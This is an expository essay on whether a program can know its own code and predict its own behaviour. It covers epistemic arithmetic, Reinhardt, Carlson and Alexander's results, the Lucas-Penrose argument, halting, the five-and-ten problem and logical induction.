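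Some philosophers doubt that any thought works like the word "I". Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, considers two ways a thought might be indexical if the mind is a kind of computer, and rejects both. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that some indexicals are essential in the sense he originally meant. We don't need to settle this dispute to see that something has to connect the text with the program's own behaviour, whether we call that link a thought or just a way of using a field. The faulty thermostat shows that the text alone cannot make the connection.

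### Is pure thought a kind of observation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, thinks there is no deep difference between deducing what *c* does and observing which code a machine is running, though the two have looked quite different so far. In *A Priori*, on the site Read the Sequences, he argues that thoughts are physical events in brains, so someone who works out by pure thought that 1 + 1 = 2 could in principle have learned this by watching the same events in another person's brain. In his view, appealing to pure thought amounts to "observing your own brain as evidence". He asks why eyes evolved if brains could produce accurate beliefs without looking at anything, and why a thirsty hunter-gatherer couldn't find water just by thinking.

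Yudkowsky does not conclude that a priori beliefs are arbitrary. On his view, natural selection can build an accurate brain even though no argument could have made it accurate. This is close to the reliabilist's view of the thermostat, on which a belief can be justified because of how someone built the program.

Yudkowsky seems to be right that a program could learn what *c* outputs at 16 degrees either by working through *c* or by watching another computer do so. But it could not learn the identity premise, "I am running *c*", by watching another computer. If a thermostat watches another one reach that conclusion, it can learn at most that the other thermostat is running *c*. Yudkowsky claims that we can know nothing a priori that we could not know equally well by observing an outside brain. If that claim is true, the identity premise is not a priori.

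A rationalist will object to the claim itself, as the philosopher Richard Chappell did in the comments on *Philosophy*, the post that also led to the argument about algorithms. The dispute there was about zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Chappell separated the question of whether zombies are conceivable from which brain processes make them seem so. He held that facts about what is conceivable can themselves be evidence, and that we need not begin from the psychological fact that people find zombies conceivable.

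An opponent replied that this psychological fact was the only evidence available, and that cognitive science could undermine it. Chappell then asked how the opponent knew what people think. He saw no reason why the chain of reasons could stop at a belief about someone's mind but not at a fact about something else.

Arithmetic is an easier case for the rationalist than zombies, since philosophers disagree about whether zombies are conceivable. A person who adds one and one does not normally reason that her brain has produced the answer two and that her brain is reliable. If she needed that premise, she would have to reason from it, and that reasoning would need another premise about her brain, and so on without end. Yudkowsky himself remarks that a mind could accept "A" and "if A, then B" without ever concluding "B", if it was not built to take that step. So at some point a thinker has to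 rely on her brain without treating it as evidence. Someone who watches another person's brain, by contrast, needs some reason to think that it is adding, and not reciting a telephone number, before she can learn anything about one and one from it.

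## Can a program know its own code and also know that it reasons truly?

Logicians have found that if an idealised program knows some arithmetic and all its conclusions are true, it can know exactly which program it is or know that all its conclusions are true, but not both. This limits its ability to prove that its own reasoning is reliable, a proof that even a thinker who has to rely on her own reasoning might like to have. A program with its own source code could look for such a proof by checking that none of its rules of inference leads from truths to a falsehood, but it cannot fully succeed.

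### A machine as a list of sentences

The result is about machines that only produce sentences. Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows. The list might begin with "1 + 1 = 2" and "There are infinitely many primes", and continue with "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". It may never end, but a program can generate it. Alexander treats the machine and its list as the same thing, which leaves open whether the machine understands any of the sentences.

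The sentences belong to the language of *epistemic arithmetic*, which Alexander takes from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro. It consists of the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, and one extra symbol, K. If φ is a sentence, Kφ means "I know that φ", and it is true when φ is on the machine's list. Four axioms describe how K behaves, where → means "if … then":

| Axiom | In words |
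|---|---|
| Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of logic | The machine knows every truth of logic |
| K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If it knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, it knows ψ |
| Kφ → φ | Whatever it knows is true |
| Kφ → KKφ | If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ |

The axiom Kφ → φ expresses *factivity*. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) explains that epistemic arithmetic also includes Peano's axioms and puts a K in front of every axiom. The machine must therefore be factive and know that it is, written as K(Kφ → φ).

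Being factive is different from knowing that one is factive. A machine is factive if it lists no falsehoods, so a machine that lists nothing is factive, while one that lists every sentence is not, because its list includes 0 = 1. A machine that lists exactly the consequences of Peano's axioms is factive but doesn't know it, because those axioms imply nothing of substance about what the machine knows.

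We also need a way to express in arithmetic that the machine knows its code. Suppose we number all programs and all sentences, and write W_m for the list of sentences that program number m generates. "φ is in W_m" is then a statement about numbers. A machine knows that its code is m if it knows, for every sentence φ, that

Kφ ↔ φ is in W_m

where ↔ means "if and only if". This is a version of the identity premise, but a weaker one, since two programs with different texts can generate the same list, just as a rule and a lookup table can give the same outputs. A machine that knew its exact text and the rules of its interpreter could deduce this weaker claim. So if factivity is incompatible with knowing the weaker claim, it is also incompatible with knowing the text and the rules.

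### How the contradiction arises

Suppose that a machine knows its code is m and knows that it is factive. By a method of Gödel's, we can construct an arithmetical sentence G that is provably equivalent to "G is not in W_m". G does not quote itself. It describes a calculation that results in G, much as a quine contains instructions for producing its own text. The machine can now reason as follows:

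1. G is true if and only if G is not in W_m. (This is a theorem of arithmetic.)
2. I know G if and only if G is in W_m. (This is my code.)
3. If I know G, then G is true. (I am factive.)
4. Suppose I know G. Then G is in W_m by line 2, so G is false by line 1. But G is true by line 3. This is impossible, so I do not know G.
5. So G is not in W_m, by line 2, and therefore G is true, by line 1.

The machine knows lines 1 to 3 and whatever follows logically from what it knows, so it knows G. But line 4 proves that it does not know G. So no machine can meet all these conditions. William Reinhardt proved a version of this result in the 1980s, and this derivation follows Alexander's.

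The contradiction depends on the machine *knowing* line 3. If the machine is factive but doesn't know that it is, we can use lines 4 and 5 to prove that G is true and that the machine doesn't know G. The machine can't give this proof because it lacks one of the premises, so no contradiction follows. Alexander points out that Reinhardt's proof relied on the machine knowing its own factivity, an assumption hidden in the general requirement that the machine know its axioms.

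The derivation uses factivity only for the sentence G. A machine that knows its code therefore can't avoid the problem by suspending judgement about a few difficult conclusions and trusting the rest, unless G is one of those few.

### Gödel, Löb and the knower

The conflict also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system containing Peano's axioms cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. One instance of factivity is "If I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Our machine knows that 0 and 1 are different, so it can conclude that it does not know that 0 = 1. Since it also knows its code, it can restate this in arithmetic as "The sentence 0 = 1 is not in W_m", which expresses its own consistency. The machine would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem if the machine is consistent.

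Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. It implies that a machine that knows its code can know "If I know φ, then φ" only if it already knows φ. For example, if such a machine does not know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes), then it cannot know that the conjecture would be true *if* it came to know the conjecture.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "If I know L, then φ". Suppose the machine knows Kφ → φ. It can then reason in four steps:

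1. If I know L, then I know that KL → φ, because L is equivalent to that.
2. If I know L, then I also know that I know it, so I can combine KL with KL → φ, and I know φ.
3. If I know φ, then φ is true. So if I know L, φ is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to L, so I have proved L. I therefore know L, and φ is true.

Gödel's second theorem is the case in which φ is 0 = 1. A consistent machine doesn't know that 0 = 1, so it can't know that if it knows 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.

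The *knower paradox*, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960, is a similar argument about ordinary knowledge. It uses the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If I knew it, it would be true, and then I would not know it. So I do not know it. But this proves the sentence, so it seems that I do know it.

Epistemic arithmetic on its own avoids the paradox because K is an *operator*, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does. Arithmetic can construct self-referring sentences only with *predicates* of numbers, such as "is prime" or "is in W_m". Cheng notes that theories which treat K as a predicate can become inconsistent. A machine can know its own factivity without paradox until it also learns its code, because learning that Kφ ↔ φ is in W_m lets it translate its operator into a predicate.

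### A machine that knows it is truthful

Reinhardt asked how much a machine that knows its own factivity could know about being a machine. He distinguished two claims that differ in the order of K and ∃, which means "there is":

- ∃e K∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e)
- K∃e ∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e)

Here φ can be a statement about a number x, such as "Program x runs forever", and W_e is the list of numbers that program e produces. The formula beginning with ∃e K means that there is a particular program that the machine knows lists exactly the numbers for which it knows φ. The formula beginning with K∃e means only that the machine knows that some such program exists. Similarly, someone at a raffle can know that one of the tickets will win without knowing which one.

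The formula with ∃e in front, often called Reinhardt's schema, is a formal version of "I am a machine, and I know which one". Reinhardt showed that it conflicts with epistemic arithmetic. He conjectured that the formula with K in front, which he called the *strong mechanistic thesis*, does not. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). A truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, but not which code it has.

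The proof is difficult because it has to avoid a circle. The machine knows Kφ → φ, so to show that everything it knows is true, we have to show that Kφ → φ is true. But that amounts to showing that everything the machine knows is true. Carlson broke the circle by dividing the machine's knowledge into stages. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2018) suggests reading K^α as knowledge after time α. At each stage, the machine can make claims only about what it knew at earlier stages, so we can prove that what it knows at one stage is true once we have proved this for all the earlier stages.

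Carlson needed more stages than there are finite numbers, so he used *ordinals*, which continue counting past them. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω·2, ω·ω and ω^ω. Carlson's proof covers every stage below ε₀·ω, where ε₀ is the first ordinal that satisfies ω^ε₀ = ε₀. The machine's knowledge "collapses" at stages ε₀, ε₀·2, ε₀·3 and so on. For example, if a statement mentions only stages before ε₀, the machine knows it at stage ε₀·2 exactly if it already knew it at stage ε₀. This lets Carlson erase the stage labels and recover a single operator K.

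Alexander proved a weaker version with simpler methods, using only the stages below ω·ω. His machine no longer has to satisfy Kφ → KKφ, and it knows only some cases of the rule that its knowledge is closed under inference.

Carlson's machine knows that it is consistent, because it knows that 0 = 1 is false and that whatever it knows is true. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem. The machine expresses its consistency with K, and without its code it cannot translate this into the arithmetical sentence that Gödel's theorem is about. It also couldn't find its code by a mechanical search. As Cheng explains, Henry Rice's theorem in recursion theory implies that no program can identify all the programs that generate a given list.

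### A machine that knows its code

Alexander's machine of 2014 has the knowledge that Carlson's lacks. To construct it, he starts with an infinite collection of theories, one for each number n. The theory Σ(n) contains:

- the axioms for K, except factivity
- Peano's axioms, extended to sentences that contain K
- the claim that the machine's code is n
- the truths of logic that result from putting particular numbers into valid formulas
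- Kφ for every φ in the theory, and therefore also KKφ, KKKφ and so on

For many values of n, the claim about the code is false. For example, if program n stops immediately and prints nothing, Σ(n) implies both that the machine knows nothing and that it knows Peano's axioms. Such a theory is like the thermostat whose string contains the wrong text.

To find a value of n for which the claim is true, Alexander uses the fact that a program can work through all the proofs from the axioms of Σ(n) and print every consequence. Let f(n) be the number of that program. The function f is computable, because a programmer can write down the program for any given n by a fixed recipe. By the recursion theorem, there is then some n for which programs n and f(n) generate the same list:

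W_n = W_f(n)

For this n, program n prints exactly the consequences of a theory that includes the claim "My code is n". If we let the machine know exactly these consequences, we can check that every axiom of Σ(n) is true of it:

- Peano's axioms are true of the whole numbers, and so are the valid formulas with numbers put into them.
- The machine knows every truth of logic and every logical consequence of what it knows, because its list contains everything that follows from Σ(n).
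- If the machine knows φ, there is a proof of φ from finitely many axioms. Σ(n) also contains those axioms with a K in front of each, and from them it follows that Kφ. So the machine knows that it knows φ.
- The machine knows φ if and only if Σ(n) implies φ, which is the case if and only if program n prints φ. So the claim about the code is true.
- Whenever Σ(n) contains Kφ as an axiom because it contains φ, the machine does know φ, since a theory implies its own axioms.

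All the axioms are therefore true, and so is everything that follows from them, which means the machine is factive. But we have proved this from outside the machine, and factivity is not one of its axioms. If Alexander had added it, he would have had to check it along with the others, and to do that he would already have had to know that all the axioms were true. The contradiction about G shows that no proof could avoid this circularity.

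By Löb's theorem, Alexander's machine knows "If I know φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already knows. It therefore has no assurance that a conclusion it has not yet reached would be true if it reached it. The machine also knows its code only sentence by sentence, through a separate axiom for each φ rather than a single axiom that covers every sentence.

Alexander's machine is close to what the 2011 commenter described, since its knowledge of its own code is coded in and none of its conclusions depend on an input. We can prove that all its conclusions are correct, but the machine cannot prove this itself.

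### Machines that vouch for each other

If a machine that knows its own code cannot certify its own reasoning, perhaps another machine could do it. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies groups of machines that each know something about the others. Suppose that A ranks above B, and B above C. He shows that there are truthful machines for both of these arrangements:

| | Each machine knows the exact code of | Each machine knows the truthfulness of |
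|---|---|---|
| Codes first | every machine, including itself | the machines below it |
| Truthfulness first | the machines below it | itself and the machines below it |

In the truthfulness-first arrangement, each machine also knows that every machine has some code. Both arrangements also work for infinitely many machines if the ranking is *well-founded*, meaning that no chain of machines goes down forever. If the machines know all the codes, Alexander can apply the recursion theorem once to the whole group and then prove that the machines are truthful, starting at the bottom. C is the lowest machine, so there is no machine below it that it could know to be truthful. B can know that C is truthful, and A can know that both B and C are, but no machine in the group knows that A is truthful.

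*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) shows that machines that know some basic facts about ordinals cannot form an endless chain in which each machine knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. In the proof, programs name ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0, and a program that prints only programs naming ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. Suppose machine A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful. A can write a program that prints every program B knows to name an ordinal. Since A knows that B is right about all of them, A knows that the new program also names an ordinal, and this ordinal is larger than any B can name. Each machine in an endless chain could therefore name larger ordinals than the next, which would give an endless descending series of ordinals, and no such series exists.

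The argument also rules out a pair of machines that fully vouch for each other, since each would have to name larger ordinals than the other. Likewise, a machine that fully vouched for itself would have to name larger ordinals than it does. This is the original conflict, reached without a sentence like G.

The restriction to machines that know about ordinals matters. Alexander also proved that, without this knowledge, some rankings with endless descending chains allow both arrangements, though his proof does not give an example.

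### What follows if people are machines?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows people are not machines. Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a sentence like G, which the machine cannot prove but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument, beginning with *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989.

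The usual reply is that the person sees only that G is true *if* the machine is consistent. The machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the machine is consistent, and Cheng notes that no general procedure can decide which programs generate consistent lists. Hilary Putnam had already criticised an earlier version of the argument.

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of an article of 1967, reconstructs Lucas's argument in twenty steps. According to Benacerraf, what it refutes is a combination of three claims about a machine W:

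- I can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W proves is something I can prove.
- W proves everything that follows from what I can prove.

A person could therefore be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to discover. Benacerraf writes, "If I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one", and adds that such a person could not obey Socrates' command to know herself. She could still prove that she is consistent, as long as she did not express this in terms of her own program. Carlson later proved that an idealised machine could consistently be in this position.

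This ignorance is different from Perry's in the supermarket. Suppose the person has the source code of another machine, which happens to be running her program. Benacerraf's argument still applies even if nobody tells her that the program is hers. She can't prove both that this machine contains basic arithmetic and that she can prove everything it proves. She does need the code, because if she only pointed at a closed box and called it W, she couldn't construct its Gödel sentence.

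Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that his argument was "a schema of disproof" rather than a direct proof that minds are more than machines. It was meant for use against any particular machine that a mechanist, someone who thinks people are machines, might propose. In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, Lucas added that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine could not model a mind. Once the mechanist does, we know that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine still cannot prove it.

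This reply is a problem for a mechanist who names a machine and claims to know for certain that it is consistent. But a mechanist can hold that people are machines without claiming to know which ones. And if Lucas can rely on the mechanist's word that W is consistent, a programmer could add "W is consistent" to W's axioms. The new machine can prove W's Gödel sentence. It has a Gödel sentence of its own, but Lucas can prove that one only if someone assures him that the new machine is consistent too.

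In a later argument, Penrose imagines a person who supposes that she is a machine F. She believes her own reasoning is sound, so on this supposition she concludes that F is sound, and that F remains sound when we add the statement "I am F" to it. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true, although the system cannot prove it. Penrose concludes that she is not F.

Cheng regards this as the most promising argument of its kind, and its status is harder to settle. A formal version needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth, and logicians disagree about which one is best. Peter Koellner formalised the argument in one such system, where it fails. His system can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind is not a machine, even for arithmetic alone. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) offers a more general objection.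 Penrose's procedure constructs a sentence from a machine's description by computable steps, so it is odd to use it to show that human reasoning is not computable. This objection implies that the argument contains a mistake but does not identify it.

Gödel concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetical questions the mind can never settle. Reinhardt proved a version of this disjunction in epistemic arithmetic with a truth predicate. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine but admitted that he could not prove it.

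All these arguments are about proof, and people learn most of what they know about themselves in other ways. Shapiro (2006) points out in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that if an idealised version of him were machine e, he could not prove this with mathematical certainty, but he might have very good inductive evidence for it. Neuroscientists might study someone for years and find that her mathematical reasoning matches a certain program. She could then reasonably believe, a posteriori, that she was very likely running that program. But if she used this belief as an axiom in her proofs, while also assuming that everything she proved was true, she could derive the contradiction about G.

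### What the idealisation leaves out

Real people and programs do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. A program with limited powers of inference could store "My code is m" and "Everything I conclude is true", and both could be true as long as it never went through the five lines about G. If it reached the end and concluded G, at least one of the claims would be false. So a real program can hold both claims and have them both be true only if something prevents it from drawing a fairly short inference. Limited time or memory might prevent it, but moving the program to a faster computer could then let it finish the inference.

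People also make mistakes, and few would claim that everything they conclude is true. If someone doesn't claim this, these theorems don't rule out her knowing her own code. Lucas thought that we can know we are consistent apart from our mistakes. But a program that lists a person's actual conclusions would have to include her mistakes, and one that left them out would describe an idealised version of her.

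The operator K also leaves out justification. Alexander's machine "knows" its code because the statement is on its list and is true. Alexander chose n to make the statement true, and the machine did nothing to find this out. An epistemologist could still ask, as with the thermostat, whether the machine is entitled to rely on the statement. The model also has no hardware, so no memory fault can make the list differ from the one program n should generate.

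Finally, these machines have no inputs and do not act. Alexander compares a knowing machine to an intelligent system left in an empty room with nothing to do except "enumerate theorems all day". Because it has no inputs, nothing it knows depends on them. It can know that its code is n, but it has no temperature reading to report or heater to switch on.

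## Can a program work out from its code what it will do?

Unlike the knowing machines in Alexander's proofs, a thermostat has something to predict about itself, which is whether the heater is about to come on. Given the text *c*, the rules of Python and the identity premise, it can substitute a reading of 17 for `t` in the last line, conclude that it will print "on", and then print it.

This prediction is easy because the program is short and its output does not depend on the prediction. Prediction becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, when a program can repeat steps without limit or when its behavior depends on its prediction.

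### Programs that may never finish

Suppose a programmer adds a search to the start of the thermostat program. Before reading the temperature, the program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on until it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The program can still have its whole source code, including the search. But it will switch the heater on only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth century.

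Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop on that input. The recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a program called `halts` could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that obtains its own text and runs `halts` to check whether D will stop on its current input. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

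Rice's theorem extends this to what programs compute. Suppose a program could tell whether any program ever prints "on". A programmer could then write a second program that runs this test on its own text, prints "off" for every input if the answer is yes, and prints "on" if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong, so the first program can't exist. The same argument works for any property that depends only on the function a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't work for properties of the text, such as being longer than a hundred characters, which a program can check by counting.

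These theorems rule out a general method, but they don't prevent a particular program from knowing that it will stop. A program that prints "I will stop" and then stops is right about itself. A programmer can make self-prediction easier by giving every loop a fixed number of repetitions, so that the program can prove from its own code that it always finishes.

### Programs that simulate themselves

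A program could try to avoid proofs by running its own code to see what it does. Suppose a thermostat must simulate itself from start to finish before it sends anything to the heater. The simulated thermostat must first simulate itself too, and so on, so the heater never receives an instruction. If the whole run took *n* steps, the simulation alone would take *n* steps and the thermostat would need at least one more to send the instruction, so *n* would be at least *n* + 1, which is impossible however fast the computer is.

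The programmer can avoid this by making the thermostat simulate only its last two lines, which read the temperature and choose the output. This gives the right answer because those lines don't use the prediction.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, originally made a similar point about size: a complete self-model would have to be as big as the agent, and "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A reader on LessWrong objected that a fractal contains exact miniature copies of itself. Another replied that this requires infinitely many parts, whereas computers have finite memories. The recursion theorem avoids the size problem but not the time problem, since a program can't always work through a complete run of its own code before it has to act.

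### Programs that defy their predictions

Now suppose the thermostat predicts its output by any method the programmer chooses, and then prints the opposite. If it predicts "on", it prints "off". Every prediction it makes is false, and if the method never reaches an answer, the thermostat never prints anything. Better mathematics would not help, because the program prints the opposite of whatever it predicts.

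An engineer can still predict this thermostat. If its method is to calculate for a million steps and guess "off" when time runs out, she can follow the calculation through to the guess and conclude that the output will be "on". She fails only if the thermostat receives her prediction and does the opposite, as it does with its own.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that we cannot always predict what a free agent will do, even if we know everything about her and her situation and she does not choose at random. The contrary thermostat supports this claim only where the agent learns of the prediction. It also shows that such cases can arise without free will.

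### The five-and-ten problem

A program can also go wrong by using a correct prediction as a reason for acting. This can happen when a program chooses by proving what would follow from each of its possible outputs, as in some versions of updateless decision theory. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and whose goal is to get as much money as possible.

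The agent has its own source code and the source code of its world, a program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of any statement of the form "If I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

We would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the ten. But consider the statement P: "If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0." The agent can reason as follows:

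1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then my search will find a proof that favours the five, and I will take the five.
2. If I take the five, I get 5, because of how the world works. So the first half of P is true.
3. If I take the five, I do not take the ten. So "If I take the ten I get 0" is also true, because in logic an if-statement is true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
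5. By Löb's theorem, anything for which I can prove a statement like line 4 is itself provable. So there is a proof of P.

If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore finds a proof and takes the five. It makes no logical mistake, and P is true, since the agent does not take the ten. But the agent treats "If I take the ten I get 0" as information about the ten, although the statement is true only because the agent does not take it. *Embedded Agency* calls such a proof *spurious*.

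*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the error to what the agent knows about its own search for proofs. In this version, the agent looks for a proof about the payoff of each action and then takes the action that seems to pay more. It makes the error only if it knows that, if a proof of "If I take the ten I get 0" exists, it will find that proof before any proof that gives the ten a different payoff. An agent with its complete source code can know this, because the order of the search is part of the code.

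An agent can choose the worse action even when it checks proofs correctly. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program and takes the action the proof supports if the proof is valid. A badly designed or malicious program can look only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem it will find one, and the agent will verify the proof and take 5 instead of 10.

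Searching for short proofs first might help in a world this simple, because the proof that taking the ten pays 10 is very short. But Slepnev points out that a programmer could lengthen that proof by adding a long calculation to the world program before it pays the 10. The proof would then have to go through the calculation, whereas a spurious proof could skip it, because a spurious proof concerns an action the agent will not take.

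*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a stranger example of why proof length is a poor guide. An agent chooses between option 1, which pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and option 2, which pays 5. It takes option 1 only if arithmetic proves that option 1 would pay 10. Suppose it took option 1. Arithmetic would then prove both that the agent takes option 1 and that this pays 10, so it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so option 1 would pay 0. This argument is a valid and fairly short proof of "If I take option 1 I get 0". But if arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, it seems wrong to say that option 1 would have paid nothing.

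Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain about itself. A commenter on *Embedded Agency* asked how an agent could know its source code perfectly, or even be sure it was a computer. This is a reasonable doubt about the identity premise, but it does not remove the problem, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way on that assumption.

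### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that prevents the spurious proofs, and Slepnev explained it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before the agent compares payoffs, it checks whether there is a proof that it will *not* take an action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

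The agent never has to carry out its threat if its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. If the system proved "I will not take the ten", the agent would take the ten and make the theorem false. So a sound system cannot prove that statement.

This also removes the spurious proof about the ten. The system can prove from the world's source code that the agent gets 10 if it takes the ten. If the system could also prove that the agent gets 0 for taking the ten, the two statements together would imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, and we have just seen that the system cannot prove this. So the only payoffs the agent can prove are the real ones, 5 and 10, and it takes the ten.

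Slepnev's agent uses a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general, to check that no proof exists, however long. The agent is therefore not an ordinary program, but its code still fully determines its choice. Anyone who assumes that its proof system is sound can deduce that it takes the ten, as we just did, but the agent cannot deduce this within the system before it chooses.

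Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of such agents, the only search order guaranteed to lead to the best action has the same effect as playing chicken. He was unhappy with this result because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code, and the rule does not carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

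The agent could avoid the problem by calculating what the world would pay any program that took the ten, whatever its code, rather than what it would itself get by taking the ten. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this gives the right payoffs in his model. He sets it aside because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, which matters when, for example, a predictor is running the same code. A commenter on *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes a similar complaint about a later proposal, saying that it amounts to causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause, and so may fail on the other problems that updateless theories were meant to solve.

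### Having the text without its consequences

An agent that plays chicken has its complete source code but does not know what it will do. Ordinary programs are often in the same position, simply because they have not finished computing. Suppose a thermostat switches the heater on if the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Its code determines whether the heater will come on, and it needs no input to work this out. But it doesn't know the answer until it has calculated the digit.

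*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If we know what program a computer is running but not its input, our uncertainty about the result is *empirical*, and we may have to look at the input to reduce it. If we know both but have not worked out the result, our uncertainty is *logical*, and we can reduce it by thinking. A program with its own code can therefore learn something new about itself without observing anything.

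Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The axioms imply every provable mathematical truth, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must already be certain what the digit is. The thermostat needs rules for assigning probabilities before it has found the proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program, called a *logical inductor*, that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day as a slow process of deduction supplies theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The program counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the price of "This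 digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader could keep selling shares and make money. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

The language can also describe the inductor's own probabilities. P_n(φ) is the probability that the inductor gives the sentence φ on day *n*. If P_n(φ) is between 0.6 and 0.8, and not too close to either end, the inductor learns to give a probability close to 1 to the sentence "P_n(φ) is between 0.6 and 0.8". If P_n(φ) is clearly outside this range, it learns to give that sentence a probability close to 0. As the days pass, these probabilities approach 1 and 0, and the required distance from the ends of the range shrinks towards zero. The result covers sequences of such sentences, one for each day, and does not establish how soon the inductor will be right about any particular one.

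The margin is there because of sentences such as "On day *n*, my probability for this sentence will be below 80%". This sentence would be false if the inductor gave it a probability of 90%, and true if the inductor gave it 50%. Traders would buy below 80 cents and sell above it, so the probability moves ever closer to 80%, until no fast method can predict which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The contrary thermostat is wrong whichever of its two outputs it gives, but a reasoner with probabilities can settle near the boundary.

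Logical inductors also trust their future opinions, in a sense that can be written very roughly as

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability of more than 95%, it would give φ at least about 95% now. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, in the exact result the inductor can access its later probabilities only with limited precision. Without this restriction, the result would fail for self-referential sentences.

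This is similar to factivity but weaker, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out, because the inductor's trust is not a proof. The inductor also becomes confident that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to a million symbols long, or up to any other length a program can calculate. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent with no limit on proof length never approaches 1.

An inductor can also form sensible expectations about halting. If the thermostat's search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture never ends, the inductor may never become certain of this. But it will learn to assign a very low probability to the search ending within any number of steps that a program can calculate in advance.

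These results show that accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs do not have to lead to paradox, but they are less useful as a guide for an actual thermostat. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be extremely long. It also does not make decisions, so it does not solve the five-and-ten problem.

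### Asking oneself

People also find things out by thinking about what they already seem to know. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025), in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, ask how philosophers can investigate a concept such as knowledge by questioning themselves. If the philosophers already know the answer, they have nothing to discover, and if they don't, they are asking the wrong people. Baumgaertner and Molyneux answer that the information is "internally available, but not freely available". Getting it takes *epistemic work*, which they measure in steps.

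They also want to explain why defining knowledge is so hard, why finding a counterexample to someone else's definition is easier, and why recognising a counterexample that someone else presents is easier still. They model a person's grasp of a concept as a black box that outputs yes or no for any case but doesn't show the rule it uses.

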